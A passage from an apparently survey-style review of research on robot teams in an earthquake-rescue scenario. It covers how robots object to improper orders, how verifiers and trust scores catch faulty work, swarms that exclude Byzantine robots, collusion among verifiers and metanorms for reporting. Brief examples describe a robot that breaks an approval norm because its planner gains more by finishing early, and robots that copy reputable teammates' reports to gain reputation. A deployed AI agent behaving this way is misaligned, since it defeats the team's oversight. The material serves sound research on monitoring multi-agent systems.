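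The fault in the software is easier to correct. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (Jackson and Williams, 2020) proposes that a robot should consider whether an order is permissible before it asks what the order means, and Jackson later reported that the algorithm fixes the problem. Suppose the firefighter says "report that room cleared" and could mean room 12 or room 14. If G1 hasn't fully scanned either room, it shouldn't ask which one the firefighter means.

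### Weighing an objection against its social cost

Objecting also has a drawback, because it threatens the violator's "face", linguists' term for the public image that people want to protect. Positive face is the wish for others' approval, and negative face is the wish to act without interference. A robot that rebukes a teammate threatens both, because it makes the teammate look bad and tries to control what they do.

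Wen and Williams (2022), in *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality*, set out a simple model of how a robot could balance the benefit of a response against this threat:

U(A) = U_M(A) + U_S(A)

U_M(A) = Σᵢ (|S_a − S_i| − |S_a − S_c|)

U_S(A) = −Σᵢ I(O_i, v) × F(v, A)

- A is a response the robot is considering. U(A) is its total value, U_M(A) its moral value and U_S(A) its social value.
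- O_i is observer number i. Both sums run over all observers, including the violator, v.
- S_a is how severe the violation actually is.
- S_i is how severe observer i thinks it is before the robot responds.
- S_c is how severe the response makes it sound.
- I(O_i, v) is how much the violator cares about looking good in front of observer i.
- F(v, A) is how much the response threatens the violator's face.

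The moral part measures how much the response corrects each observer's view of the violation, on the assumption that observers come to believe whatever severity the robot conveys. Wen and Williams also offer a version that penalizes dishonesty by subtracting a further β × |S_a − S_c| for each observer. The weight β could depend on the robot's role, and be higher for a teacher than for a tour guide.

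Suppose severity runs from 0 to 10, and the commander and a second firefighter can hear the exchange. The firefighter who gives the order puts a weight of 0.2 on their self-image, 0.5 on the commander's opinion and 0.3 on the second firefighter's. G1 can hint by asking whether the firefighter is sure, which conveys a severity of 2 and has a face threat of 1. Or it can rebuke the firefighter for breaking a safety rule, which conveys a severity of 9 and has a face threat of 6. Silence has no face threat, but it conveys a severity of 0 if observers take it to mean that nothing is wrong.

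In the mild case, the firefighter tells G1 to report that a bare storeroom is clear a few seconds before the scan ends. The actual severity is 2. The firefighter thinks it is 0, the commander 2 and the colleague 1, so their errors add up to 3. In the severe case, the firefighter orders G1, without the commander's approval, into a room where a survivor lies under a cracked ceiling. The actual severity is 9. The firefighter thinks it is 4, the commander 9 and the colleague 7, so their errors add up to 7.

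| Response | Mild: moral + social = total | Severe: moral + social = total |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | −3 + 0 = −3 | −20 + 0 = −20 |
| Hint | 3 − 1 = 2 | −14 − 1 = −15 |
| Rebuke | −18 − 6 = −24 | 7 − 6 = 1 |

The hint to the mild violator removes all 3 points of error and carries a social penalty of 1. The rebuke would raise the total error from 3 points to 21, or 7 for each of the three observers, so its moral value is 3 − 21 = −18. In the severe case, the rebuke scores higher than the hint. The dishonesty penalty wouldn't change the best response's score in either case, because both best responses convey the true severity.

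Private responses also score higher in the model. If G1 rebuked the severe violator on a private channel, it would correct an error of 5 with a social penalty of only 0.2 × 6, so the total would be 3.8 instead of 1. The colleague would still underestimate the violation, but the formula includes only people who hear the response.

The score also doesn't account for whether the response stops the violation. A rebuke that might save a survivor scores 1, with the survivor's danger counted only in the severity of the violation. If the firefighter were about to walk into the room in person, a rebuke that stopped them would score the same as one they ignored.

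### Why the model is too simple

Wen and Williams call their model naive and published it mainly to show what a better one would need. The model treats all observers alike, although correcting the violator may matter more than correcting a bystander, who may have no misconception. Some bystanders may have broken the same norm without knowing it, and a correction would embarrass them too. Victims may be glad that somebody spoke up, or they may resent a robot that denies them the chance to defend themselves.

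Adding up the face threat over observers is also unrealistic. Losing face in front of twelve people is much worse than in front of two, but losing it in front of 112 is hardly worse than in front of 102. In the formula, ten more listeners always add the same amount if the violator cares equally about each of them. A robot speaking on a commander's open radio channel could therefore judge every honest rebuke too threatening to the violator's face.

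Embarrassment can also be a benefit. It may comfort the victims, make the lesson easier to remember or, in Confucian ethics, help the violator develop a sense of shame. But Wen and Williams warn that a robot that gave this benefit too much weight might look for chances to shame people in public.

Finally, the model treats the actual severity of a violation as known, but people from different cultures may disagree about it, and so may two firefighters from the same station. A robot that is confident in its own severity estimate and announces every violation would also be policing its teammates, which Wen and Williams see as a danger of the whole approach.

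### Matching the refusal to the request

When a teammate's violation is an order to the robot, the robot responds by refusing. Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) distinguish between when a robot should refuse and how. Most experiments study how it should refuse.

*Tact in Noncompliance* (Jackson, Wen and Williams, 2019) showed 58 people online videos of a robot teaching two students the game Battleship. When one student left the room, the other asked the robot for a hint about how to win, or asked it to check the absent student's wallet for money. The robot either questioned whether the student should be asking or rebuked the student ("You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!"). Each participant saw all four combinations of request and response.

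Participants found the rebuke far too harsh for the request for a hint, and this was the only combination that clearly made the robot less likeable. Weaker evidence suggested that the question was too mild for the wallet. Jackson and colleagues conclude that a robot should match the harshness of its refusal to the seriousness of the offence and, when in doubt, risk being too gentle rather than too harsh.

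That advice is sound if the aim is to be liked. But G1 might reasonably accept being liked less to keep everyone out of the room with the cracked ceiling.

Another result fits poorly with the moral part of the proportionality model, which assumes that a harsher reply makes observers think the violation more severe. Participants' ratings of how severe the request was, and of whether the robot could permissibly comply, depended on the request and not on whether the robot replied with a rebuke or a pointed question. This is consistent with the computer experiment if norms weaken because the robot seems willing to comply, since both replies about the wallet showed disapproval. In that case, G1 has to object but gains little by objecting harshly.

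### Which reason to give

An order can be both wrong and impossible. If the firefighter orders G1 to enter an occupied room without approval, through a doorway that is too narrow, G1 could cite the norm, the doorway or both when it refuses. Hanson, Briggs and colleagues studied this choice in 2025 with 97 people online, in *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*. In their videos, someone told a small robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto a sleeping person. The cup was empty or held water or hot coffee. The robot was more likely to fail at dropping the cup than at pushing it, and certain to fail at throwing it. Each participant saw three of the nine possible orders and chose the best of four refusals to each.

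| Refusal | Times chosen, out of 291 |
|---|---|
| Cites the norm only | 132 (45%) |
| Cites the norm and the robot's inability | 126 (43%) |
| Gives no reason | 20 (7%) |
| Cites the robot's inability only | 13 (4%) |

The choices barely changed with the contents of the cup or the difficulty of the task. People who wanted only the norm as a reason often felt that the robot's aim should not affect whether it throws coffee at someone. Those who wanted both reasons thought the second would help users understand the robot or discourage them from asking again.

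The case for citing the norm is even stronger in a team. If G1 mentions only the narrow doorway, the firefighter may send D, which can fit through. If G1 cites the norm, the firefighter also learns how to get the order approved. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) proposes a chain of command through which a user can override a robot's objection. Here the commander can approve entry, although G1 still wouldn't fit through the doorway.

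The result is less useful for deciding whether the robot should also mention its inability. Hanson and colleagues had told participants beforehand what the robot could do, so the extra reason gave them little new information. Participants also had plenty of time. A firefighter who doesn't know G1's width needs to hear that it can't fit through the doorway, but perhaps after G1's first sentence.

### Blunt, formal, familiar or vague

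In *What a Thing to Say!*, Mott, Fanganello and Williams (2024) tested which of the ways people soften criticism suit a robot. Thirty-one people recruited at a university each played a worker whose teammate had left the room. Following prompts on a laptop, they made four kinds of improper request to a robot with an animated face: to give out the teammate's payment code, to falsify the team's time, to agree that the teammate was incompetent and to join in a harmless prank. The robot had four replies, and each participant heard every reply to every kind of request. In 2026, Mott, Smith and colleagues repeated the study online with 200 people, who each watched four videos (*We Don't Ask Such Things*). Ratings are on a scale of 1 to 7, with the 2024 figure given first.

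| Reply | Effective | Appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt: "No, that is absolutely wrong. Your request is unacceptable." | 5.32, 5.17 | 5.11, 5.76 |
| Formal: apologises and says it has a duty to remind the person that the team doesn't ask such things | 5.00, 5.13 | 5.85, 6.14 |
| Familiar: calls the person "friend" and asks if they want to get the team into trouble | 4.12, 4.63 | 4.62, 5.24 |
| Vague: "I'm surprised you asked that! What a thing to say." | 3.65, 4.05 | 4.62, 5.14 |

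Participants in both studies preferred the blunt and formal replies. Both papers recommend "bounded proportionality", in which a robot varies its harshness with the offence but always speaks directly. They suggest the blunt reply for violations with material consequences, such as cheating, and the formal one for social offences.

The evidence for speaking directly is good, although each style was tested in only one wording. The familiar and vague replies also never clearly refuse, and one participant complained that they couldn't tell whether the robot meant yes or no. People may have disliked the lack of a clear answer more than the style.

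The evidence for varying the harshness is weaker. In the 2024 study, the best reply depended partly on the request. The larger study provided evidence against this for effectiveness and was inconclusive for appropriateness. Its participants thought the formal reply was more polite than the requests deserved, yet they rated it the most appropriate of the four and about as effective as the blunt one. A robot that always used the formal reply would have done well for every request in these studies. However, none of the requests put anyone in physical danger, and a long apology is a poor way to stop someone who is about to get hurt.

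When the 2026 participants wrote about what else they would want to know, about 20 of the 200 asked about the robot's data collection, including whether it would report the incident to a supervisor. Others asked what authority it had over its teammates. If G1 logs every improper order for the firefighter's employer, even a courteous refusal is a threat. The face term in the proportionality model doesn't cover career consequences such as lost promotions.

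### Anger after a polite reminder

One participant in the 2026 study thought a harsher reply would be fair if the person had a history of such requests. A set of experiments from 2025 looked at what a robot should do after a polite reminder fails. In one, 98 people in the United States watched videos of a lifelike android confronting someone who had ignored dietary advice, a smoking ban or COVID-19 rules. The android always began with a polite appeal, then either repeated it politely, gave reasons, showed displeasure or showed anger. Participants rated each version.

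Participants favoured anger most when someone broke COVID-19 rules and displeasure most when someone broke a smoking ban. They had no clear preference when someone broke a diet, which mainly harmed the violator. People who cared more about following rules viewed the negative reactions more favourably, while more agreeable people viewed them less favourably. In a further experiment with 100 people, the angrier manner seemed to suit the android better than a small, childlike robot, which did better with displeasure.

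These results suggest that G1 could speak more sharply the second time a firefighter orders a false report, because survivors would bear the harm. Every scenario included an earlier reminder, so the results don't show that the reminder makes anger acceptable. When the researchers call anger effective, they mean that viewers judged it so, since nobody measured whether a smoker put out a cigarette.

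### Would people behave differently?

None of these experiments measured how often people broke the norm again. The 31 people in the 2024 study came closest to breaking a norm themselves, but their requests for the payment code were scripted and they had no reason to want it. Someone who has watched a stranger ask for the code may admire a firm refusal, but a tired firefighter who wants to leave a dangerous floor may take the same words as an insult and switch the robot off.

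Onlookers' opinions still matter, because a team includes people who watch others being corrected. Their opinions also help designers reject bad designs. If most viewers of a short video can't tell that a robot has refused, a firefighter in a noisy corridor won't either. But popular replies are not always good. Hanson and colleagues cite work by Jackson and others suggesting that a robot that closely follows people's expectations of politeness may reinforce sexist stereotypes. Most participants in these studies lived in the United States, and politeness norms differ between countries.

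A better test would use firefighters in training. Some would work with a robot that objects to a skipped scan, some with one that silently refuses and some with one that complies. The researchers would then count skipped scans in the next exercise, without the robot. This would test both the effect of silence and the value of a rebuke, without relying on people to predict their own behaviour.

### When the violator is a robot

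Suppose G2 drives into an occupied room without approval. Jackson and colleagues treat the robot that refuses as having no face to lose, and the same applies to a robot that breaks a norm. In the proportionality model, the face threat to G2 is therefore zero, so correcting it has no social cost and the best response states the severity of the violation exactly. The correction has a moral benefit only if G2's software stores an estimate of severity that a message can change.

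The experiments on politeness therefore have no direct application to G2. An apology before the objection would only take up radio time. What could work depends on why G2 broke the norm:

- If it took the survivor for a pile of coats, G1 can send the thermal image that shows a person, which is an argument G2's planner can use.
- If its planner accepts the penalty for entering because it earns more by finishing early, it needs a different incentive, such as a larger penalty.
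- If it goes on entering whatever the others send, the commander can exclude it from floors where people may be trapped.

The case is less certain for a robot that runs on a language model, because the wording of a rebuke could change its next action. Such a change wouldn't be embarrassment, and results from human participants can't predict which wording would work.

People may still be involved when one robot corrects another. If the violator is H, the borrowed robot, a public rebuke may embarrass the operator from the agency that owns it, so a private message to the operator may be wiser. If two firefighters saw G2 go in and G1 corrects it by radio, they won't know about the correction. As far as they can tell, G2 broke the approval norm and G1 let it pass. The participants in the computer experiment were onlookers too, and what they saw changed their view of what was permissible. No experiment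 has tested this with two robots, but G1 could easily say aloud that G2 needed the commander's approval.

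## How robots check one another's work

G1 can object to a violation by G2 only if somebody has noticed it. The scan norm is especially hard to enforce because the robot that reports a room as cleared is often the only one that went inside. D can verify scans by filming through the windows and judging whether each one was complete, but glare and furniture will sometimes make its judgments wrong.

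### What a verifier's report is worth

A verifier can fail good work or pass bad work, so it has two error rates. Its true-positive rate is the share of successes it recognises as successes, and its true-negative rate is the share of failures it recognises as failures. Suppose 75% of G1's scans are complete, and D recognises a complete scan 90% of the time and an incomplete one 80% of the time. On average, 100 scans then turn out like this:

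| | D reports success | D reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| Scan complete | 67.5 | 7.5 |
| Scan incomplete | 5 | 20 |

D reports 27.5 failures and is right about 20 of them, so the chance of a real failure is 0.73. If a second verifier with the same error rates also reports a failure, and its mistakes are independent of D's, the chance rises to

0.25 × 0.8² / (0.25 × 0.8² + 0.75 × 0.1²) = 0.96

If the second verifier only watches D's footage and makes the same mistakes, its report adds nothing and the chance stays at 0.73. Real verifiers usually fall between this case and full independence. If the second verifier copies D's verdict half the time and judges independently otherwise, the chance is 0.81, so most of the benefit is lost.

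A favourable report also doesn't guarantee that a scan is complete. When D passes a scan, the probability that it is complete is 67.5 / 72.5, or 0.93, just below the 0.95 that G1 needed when missing a survivor was nineteen times as bad as saving time was good. If a second, independent check also passed the scan, the probability would rise to 0.98.

### Separate scores for doing and verifying

Grillo, Carpin and colleagues, in *Trust as a Metric for Auction-based Task Assignment in a Cooperative Team*, treat doing an action and verifying it as separate abilities. In one of their examples, a humanoid robot takes ingredients out of a fridge, and an antenna inside detects the tags on them. The antenna can't fetch anything, but it can tell whether the robot did. They designed the framework for robots from different makers that join and leave a team without knowing one another's abilities. It assigns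 each action by auction:

1. The robot in charge of a plan announces an action.
2. Robots that can perform it bid. They send their estimates of how well they and others perform it, and of how well they verify it.
3. The auctioneer chooses the bidder with the highest perceived competence. If no bidder reaches a threshold, which is higher for important actions, it asks a human supervisor to step in.
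4. The winner acts, and every robot that can verify the action votes on whether it succeeded. The winner can vote too.
5. The robots share their votes and update their scores.

A robot's reliability, as another robot sees it, is the share of its observed attempts that the observer judged successful. Its skill as a verifier, which Grillo and colleagues call verification trustworthiness, depends on how many verifiers agree with it. For one action, the score is

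V = (votes that agree − votes that disagree) / all votes

where the verifier's own vote counts as agreeing. If D and G2 pass a scan and G1 fails it, D and G2 each score 1/3 and G1 scores −1/3. The framework averages these scores over all the actions of that kind that the robot has verified.

An "individualistic" auctioneer relies only on its own estimate of a bidder's reliability. A "collectivistic" one averages everybody's estimates, weighted by their verification scores:

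competence of bidder j = Σ(V_l × R_lj) / ΣV_l

where R_lj is robot l's estimate of j's reliability.

The framework has three ways to handle new robots. In "boot mode", auctioneers rely on a robot's own claims for a fixed number of trials. "Window mode" also starts from those claims, then counts only recent observations. The third mode puts a confidence interval around the observed success rate. An optimistic auctioneer uses the top of the interval, and a pessimistic one uses the bottom.

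The robots measure agreement instead of learning one another's true-positive and true-negative rates, and agreement can be a poor substitute. Suppose 95% of scans are complete and most verifiers are accurate. A verifier that passes everything without looking is right 95% of the time, whereas D is right 89.5% of the time (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.8). D would probably get the lower score, although of the two, only D would catch an incomplete scan. Separate scores for judging successes and failures would avoid this.

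### Simulated votes

When every simulated verifier was accurate, the framework generally found the best robot for each action. The more revealing tests had two auctioneers and five robots, one of which succeeded 90% of the time. The individualistic auctioneer assigned one action 333 times, and the collectivistic one assigned two actions 333 times each. The table shows how many times they chose the best robot.

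| Verifiers | Individualistic auctioneer | Collectivistic auctioneer |
|---|---|---|
| Auctioneers guess, the other three are always right | 3 | 312 and 294 |
| Auctioneers are always right, the other three guess | 279 | 239 and 312 |
| Auctioneers are always right, the other three are always wrong | 278 | 4 and 3 |

Pooling opinions made up for an auctioneer's inability to judge for itself. Three verifiers that guessed did little harm because they often disagreed with one another, which lowered their weights. But when three verifiers were always wrong in the same way, they formed a majority, and the formula gave the two accurate verifiers negative weights. Praise from the accurate verifiers then counted against a robot. Grillo and colleagues rightly call verifiers that are always wrong unrealistic, but three robots that misjudge the same smoky room would outvote two accurate ones there in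 the same way.

A larger simulation had 50 robots with success rates from 51% to 100%, and verifiers that were right 51% to 100% of the time. After more than 14,000 actions, the pooled scores almost matched the true success rates, but only after rescaling. The robot that never failed had a raw score of 0.83 because imperfect verifiers had marked some of its good work as failed. That score is enough to win an auction, but a team that required 0.9 for a dangerous job would call a supervisor every time, even though one of its robots never failed.

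### One NAO and two Peppers

Grillo and colleagues also tried the framework on three humanoid robots, a small NAO and two larger Peppers. The actions were spoken reminders, "Take the medicine" and "Drink some water", and the listening robots used speech recognition to verify them. The speaker always counted its own attempt as a success. In each run, one Pepper auctioned the first reminder 30 times, and the other did the same with the second.

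When the researchers turned the Peppers down to 20% volume and left NAO at full volume, the individualistic Peppers still gave themselves 22 and 19 of their 30 turns. The other robots' verdicts had corrected the collectivistic Peppers' view of themselves, so these Peppers gave NAO 28 of the 30 turns for each reminder.

In another run, all three robots spoke at full volume, but one Pepper stood five metres away, too far to hear the others or be heard. The collectivistic robots gave nearly all the work to NAO. This would suit a patient sitting near NAO, but not one beside the distant Pepper. Grillo and colleagues acknowledge that the framework measures how robots perceive one another, not how well they perform. D's view through the window has the same limitation.

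### RoboTrust and reaching agreement

Sometimes there is no finished job to judge, because the robots are still trying to agree on a value, such as how far down a corridor a gas leak is. In a consensus protocol, each robot repeatedly moves its own value towards those of its neighbours, the robots whose messages it uses. Mikulski, Lewis and colleagues, in *Trust Method for Multi-Agent Consensus*, proposed in 2012 that robots weight these values by trust:

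new value = (1 − ε) × old value + ε × weighted average

The step size ε lies between 0 and 1, and the average includes the robot's own value with a weight of 1. Suppose G1 puts the leak at 10 metres, G2 at 20 and D at 30, and G1 trusts G2 at 0.5 and D at 0.9. The weighted average is (10 + 10 + 27) / 2.4, or 19.6. With ε at 0.1, G1's estimate moves to about 11.0 metres. A robot that G1 trusts at 0 has no influence on its estimate.

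RoboTrust, the algorithm that sets these weights, calculates trust as the lowest success rate over several stretches of recent history. The shortest stretch is τ + 1 observations, where τ is the tolerance, and the longest is c + 1, where c is the confirmation. With τ = 3 and c = 5, G1 looks at G2's last four, five and six actions. If only the latest was bad, the rates are 3/4, 4/5 and 5/6, so trust is 0.75. Four consecutive bad actions reduce trust to zero, and restoring it fully takes six consecutive good ones. Mikulski and colleagues wanted robots to lose trust faster than they gain it. Newcomers start with no trust.

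The robots' values provably converge if the communication network is fixed and strongly connected, meaning that information from each robot can reach every other robot, directly or through intermediaries. The proof also requires constant trust weights above zero, since a trust of zero cuts a link. RoboTrust changes the weights as it runs, so the proof doesn't cover it.

Mikulski and colleagues simulated changing trust with three agents. An agent judged another favourably if the other's value moved towards its own. One agent lost all trust in its only neighbour and stopped moving for 22 steps, although neither was faulty. The group agreed after 473 steps. But this rule rewards conformity. If D has found the leak and correctly keeps its value at 30 metres, the others may lose trust in it for not moving towards their values. The researchers chose the rule as an arbitrary example. A rescue team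 would do better to judge the quality of D's measurements.

### Swarms with Byzantine members

The largest experiments on robots checking one another have used swarms, groups of many simple robots without a leader. Researchers call a robot Byzantine if a fault or an attack keeps it from behaving as intended. *Managing Byzantine Robots via Blockchain Technology* (Strobel, Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo, 2018) showed in a proof of concept that a swarm could use a blockchain to identify and exclude such robots. A blockchain is a shared record that every robot keeps a copy of and that no single robot can secretly alter. The robots can also run a program on it, called a smart contract, that applies the same rules to all of them.

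In *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy* (Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo, 2023), robots drove around a floor of black and white tiles, estimated what share was white, and paid 40 tokens to submit each estimate. A smart contract rejected estimates too far from the swarm's current average. It refunded the robots whose estimates it accepted and divided the tokens from the rejected estimates among them. If it rejected 3 of 16 estimates, the other 13 robots would each gain about 9 tokens. Robots that kept sending bad estimates ran out of tokens and could no longer influence the result.

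The true share was 25%. With 24 physical robots, 9 of which always reported 0%, the median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points. If all 24 had reported equally often and the 15 honest ones had been exactly right, a plain average would have been about 9 points too low. The method also worked with 120 simulated robots, 30 of them Byzantine. It isn't secure if more than half the swarm is Byzantine.

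*Swarm Oracle* (Pacheco, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gave more weight to robots with better records. Twelve physical robots had to agree on the colour of a landmark, and each staked part of its reputation on its reports. Robots holding more than two thirds of the available stakes had to take part in a decision, which was then settled by a majority of the stakes taking part. Attackers with less than a third of the reputation therefore can't block a decision by staying silent, because the other robots hold enough to decide without them. They can't win a vote either, because that would take more than a third.

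Up to four of the twelve robots attacked by lying, staying silent, doing both or physically blocking the landmark. In 200 trials with physical robots, including some without attackers, the swarm never agreed on a wrong answer. In 5 of 400 longer simulated runs, all with four attackers, the attackers ended up with more than 60% of the reputation. Four attackers is exactly the swarm's limit, so a single accidental fault in an honest robot could exceed it.

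Membership was fixed in those swarms. *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes a swarm in which robots could join during the mission and vote others out. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group that governs itself through smart contracts. Each robot with a vote listed the robots it suspected, and the swarm removed any robot that appeared on at least half the lists. Newcomers could vote only after a probation period.

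The researchers simulated a healthy swarm of 12 robots that Byzantine newcomers kept joining. When newcomers had to contribute ten valid estimates before voting, the Byzantine share rose as high as 80% but fell below a third once newcomers stopped arriving. When newcomers needed only one valid estimate, the Byzantine robots voted out the honest ones. A demonstration with eight physical robots followed a similar pattern. Zakir and colleagues also applied the 2023 token method to an open swarm, where it failed if half the robots were Byzantine at the start. Honest newcomers couldn't correct the estimate because the smart contract rejected their reports as outliers.

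In *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems* (Ballotta, Vékássy and colleagues, 2025), robots judge a message by physical evidence about its sender, such as the direction a radio signal comes from, rather than by its content. Each message gets a trust reading between 0 and 1. A robot subtracts one half from each reading, adds up the results for each neighbour, and ignores any neighbour whose total is negative. It also stays close to its own starting value at first, because early readings are unreliable. Doing so for longer tends to make the final agreement more accurate but slower to reach.

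This method provably works with any number of malicious robots if the readings are right on average and the honest robots are well enough connected to agree without the malicious ones. Methods that filter out extreme values usually need a much denser network. In simulations with 20 honest vehicles and 10 malicious ones, about 40% of the readings for malicious vehicles wrongly suggested that they were honest. With slow enough settings, the honest vehicles still nearly always agreed on a speed close to the one they would have chosen without the malicious vehicles.

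Checks achieve much less with a single reading per robot. *Exploiting Trust for Resilient Hypothesis Testing with Malicious Robots* (2023) reports a hardware test in which most of the robots were malicious and a central computer still misjudged traffic conditions about 30% of the time.

| Method | Faulty robots tested | Result | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token economy (Strobel and colleagues) | 9 of 24, physical | Median error under 2.2 points | Half the swarm |
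| Staked reputation (Pacheco and colleagues) | 4 of 12, physical | No wrong agreement | A third of the reputation |
| Voting after probation (Zakir and colleagues) | Up to 80% for a time, simulated | Fell below a third | Faulty robots must not gain control of the vote |
| Physical trust readings (Ballotta and colleagues) | 10 of 30, simulated | Agreement close to normal | No fixed number |

These results don't transfer easily to the earthquake team. It has only three robots, so one faulty robot is a third of the team. The swarm robots could all measure the same floor, but G1 may be the only robot that has entered room 12. Physical readings would expose an impostor posing as G2, but not a cracked scanner on the real G2.

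### Verifiers that share a fault

Agreement can be a sign of trustworthiness or of collusion. Grillo and colleagues treat a verifier that agrees with others as more trustworthy. In simulations by Zakir and colleagues, robots flagged possible collusion when three or more robots sent nearly identical estimates. This rule caught coordinated attackers, but the swarm sometimes also removed honest robots, because robots that measure the same floor well come to agree.

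Agreement between verifiers is stronger evidence when their errors have different causes. If D's camera and G1's wheel log both indicate that G1 left after two minutes, the agreement is strong evidence, because glare that could mislead the camera wouldn't affect the wheel log. Two drones with identical cameras at the same window provide little more evidence than one. A second verifier with a different kind of sensor may therefore be more useful than a slightly more accurate copy of the first.

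Reports also stop being independent when robots copy one another. Pacheco and colleagues warn that a robot could wait for reports from reputable teammates and repeat them to gain reputation. They suggest that robots submit encrypted votes and reveal them only after voting closes. A rescue team could use a simpler version, in which D commits to a verdict before it sees anyone else's.

The team can also measure shared errors directly. If D and another verifier each wrongly reject 10% of complete scans, and their errors are independent, they should both reject the same complete scan about 1% of the time. If they both do so 8% of the time, the team should count their two votes as little more than one.

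### False accusations

The more reliable a robot is, the more likely a failure report about it is to be false. If G1 completed 98% of its scans, D would correctly report 1.6 failures per 100 scans and wrongly report 9.8. Only 14% of D's failure reports would be true, even though D is as accurate as before.

One false accusation can have lasting effects. In the test with all three robots at full volume, a collectivistic team misheard a Pepper's first attempt at its reminder. NAO, which had a clean record, then had the higher score, and the Pepper got only 1 of 30 turns. Similarly, two honest robots in the token economy sent poor estimates early on, when they had seen few tiles, and afterwards earned substantially less than the other honest robots.

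The response should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. A 73% chance that a scan was incomplete justifies spending a few minutes scanning room 12 again, but it doesn't justify expelling G1, because the team would lose all of G1's future scans. The team should have independent reports about several rooms before expelling G1.

### Robots that never get another chance

A robot can also lose work by underrating itself, even if no other robot accuses it. Grillo and colleagues simulated a perfect robot that rated itself at 0.8 and two rivals that rated themselves perfect but succeeded only 70% of the time. During the 50-trial boot phase, the overconfident rivals got all the work. Once the other robots had seen the rivals fail often enough, the auctioneers tried the perfect robot and then kept choosing it. But when it rated itself at 0.6, its rating stayed below the rivals' 70% success rate,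 so it never got a job that could have shown its true ability.

Optimistic confidence intervals help because a robot that fails early can keep a high upper limit. With the 90% interval that Grillo and colleagues used, the limit is 0.95 after one failure in one attempt and 0.78 after two failures in two attempts. In the simulation, this let the best robot win most auctions from the start. It doesn't guarantee that the best robot will win, because a robot with a limit of 0.95 still loses every auction to a rival that hasn't failed yet. The misheard Pepper's team was also using optimistic intervals.

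The token economy gives every robot a basic income regardless of performance, but the payments become rarer, coming at blocks 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Blocks are at least 15 seconds apart, so a robot repaired just after block 1,024, more than four hours into a mission, would wait more than four hours for its next payment. Pacheco and colleagues' system handles this better because each robot stakes a fixed fraction of its current reputation. Even a robot with a poor record can keep reporting with a small weight, and it can regain reputation if it recovers.

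The simplest solution for a rescue team is to schedule trials. The team could give every twentieth low-risk room to a robot that hasn't worked recently, whatever its score, and have a second robot check the result. The trials would be slightly inefficient, but they would show whether a repaired scanner works.

### Who checks the verifier?

Grillo and colleagues decided against adding verifiers to judge other verifiers, because those would need verifiers of their own, and so on without end. Their consensus score avoids this regress but requires trusting the majority. They suggest giving more weight to verifiers that have proved accurate, for instance as judged by a human supervisor.

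The team can also end the regress by testing the verifier on cases whose answers are already known. Before the mission, it could have G1 stop some scans halfway on purpose and see whether D notices. This would measure D's two error rates separately and expose a verifier that passes everything. However, the test needs a fair number of trials. With ten incomplete scans, a measured rate of 80% has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, and with a hundred it is still 4. The results also apply only to similar conditions, so a test in clear air is weak evidence of how D will perform in smoke.

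Sometimes the team learns later whether D was right. If firefighters find a survivor in a room that D passed, the team should lower its trust in D for that kind of room and recheck D's other verdicts there. But undiscovered failures won't count against D, so its record will look better than it should.

### Metanorms and the duty to report

D might notice a violation and say nothing. Reporting uses battery and radio time, and D's planner may gain nothing from it. To discourage this, a metanorm penalises agents that fail to report or punish a violation they observed. The political scientist Robert Axelrod studied the idea in 1986 with simulated players who could cheat and punish cheats at some loss to themselves. Punishment tended to die out because each player left it to others, but the norm against cheating survived when players also punished those who had failed to punish a cheat. José Galán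 and Luis Izquierdo later reran the simulations and found that longer runs or slightly different settings could reverse such results.

Swarm Oracle has a rule that works somewhat like a metanorm, although Pacheco and colleagues don't call it one. After each agreement, the system creates new reputation tokens for the majority and none for robots that stayed silent. In the standard settings, each agreement adds tokens equal to a third of the original supply, so a robot that starts with 8.3% of all tokens and stays silent holds 4.2% after three agreements. The rule penalises robots for failing to report on a landmark rather than for failing to report a teammate, but the incentive is similar.

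A metanorm also penalises robots that can't report. Pacheco and colleagues point out that a robot that stays silent because its wheels are broken looks the same as one that stays silent on purpose. Likewise, D may have been facing the other way, or concrete may have blocked its radio. To enforce a metanorm fairly, the team needs evidence of what D saw, which means more monitoring. If every robot also has to watch whether every other robot reports, a team of three has 6 such relationships to monitor and a team of 24 has 552.

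Heavy penalties for staying silent encourage false accusations. Suppose D's planner deducts 2 points for each report, and the team detects 10% of the violations that D sees but doesn't report. With a penalty of 40 points, D loses 4 points on average by staying silent about a real violation, so it should report whenever it estimates the probability of a violation to be above 50%. With a penalty of 400 points, it should report anything with a probability above 5%, and up to 19 out of 20 of its least certain reports would be false. A penalty for false reports would counteract this, but if it were too high, D would stay silent again.

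The team could avoid much of this problem by requiring D only to send the footage and its estimated probability of an error whenever that estimate exceeds, say, 30%, with no penalty if the suspicion proves wrong. D would then report "65% likely that G1 missed the far corner" instead of having to decide whether to accuse G1, and another robot could check the corner.

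## Trust, persuasion and monitoring combined in a mission

D's suspicion about the far corner is useful only if the team has time to deal with it. During a search, estimating trust, arguing about reports and checking scans all compete for the commander's attention. Webb and Hunt propose active trust management, a framework that organises this work before, during and after a mission. It aims to "satisfice" trust, which means keeping it sufficient for the task rather than as high as possible.

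### The three phases

Before the mission, human team members complete a short survey on how much they trust each robot. They also learn how the robots make decisions and where they are likely to fail. The team then agrees on a concept of operations, which sets out who is responsible for what and when a robot should have more or less autonomy. For example, a slow rover might be allowed to map an empty building alone, while an unreliable drone near civilians might need closer human control. A team that has only just met its robots has little time for this preparation, so Webb and Hunt suggest that emergency services standardise their approach.

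During the mission, the team repeats a loop:

1. The robots log signs of trust, such as how often people override them and how quickly people respond. Webb and Hunt leave out survey questions, which would be unwelcome in a real emergency.
2. Each robot updates two models, one of its artificial trust in its teammates and one of their natural trust in it. Both can be Bayesian networks, as in OPTIMo.
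3. The team compares these estimates with the trust that the next task requires. Hunt and colleagues point out that only the members who take part in a task need enough trust in one another, so distrust of G2 need not delay a job for G1 and D.
4. If trust is too low, a robot can explain itself or apologise, or a person can take more control. If trust is too high, the robot can warn people about its limits.

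After the mission, the team checks the estimates against what people did and adjusts how much weight each sign gets. It can also simulate what would have happened if, for example, G1 had explained a delay sooner.

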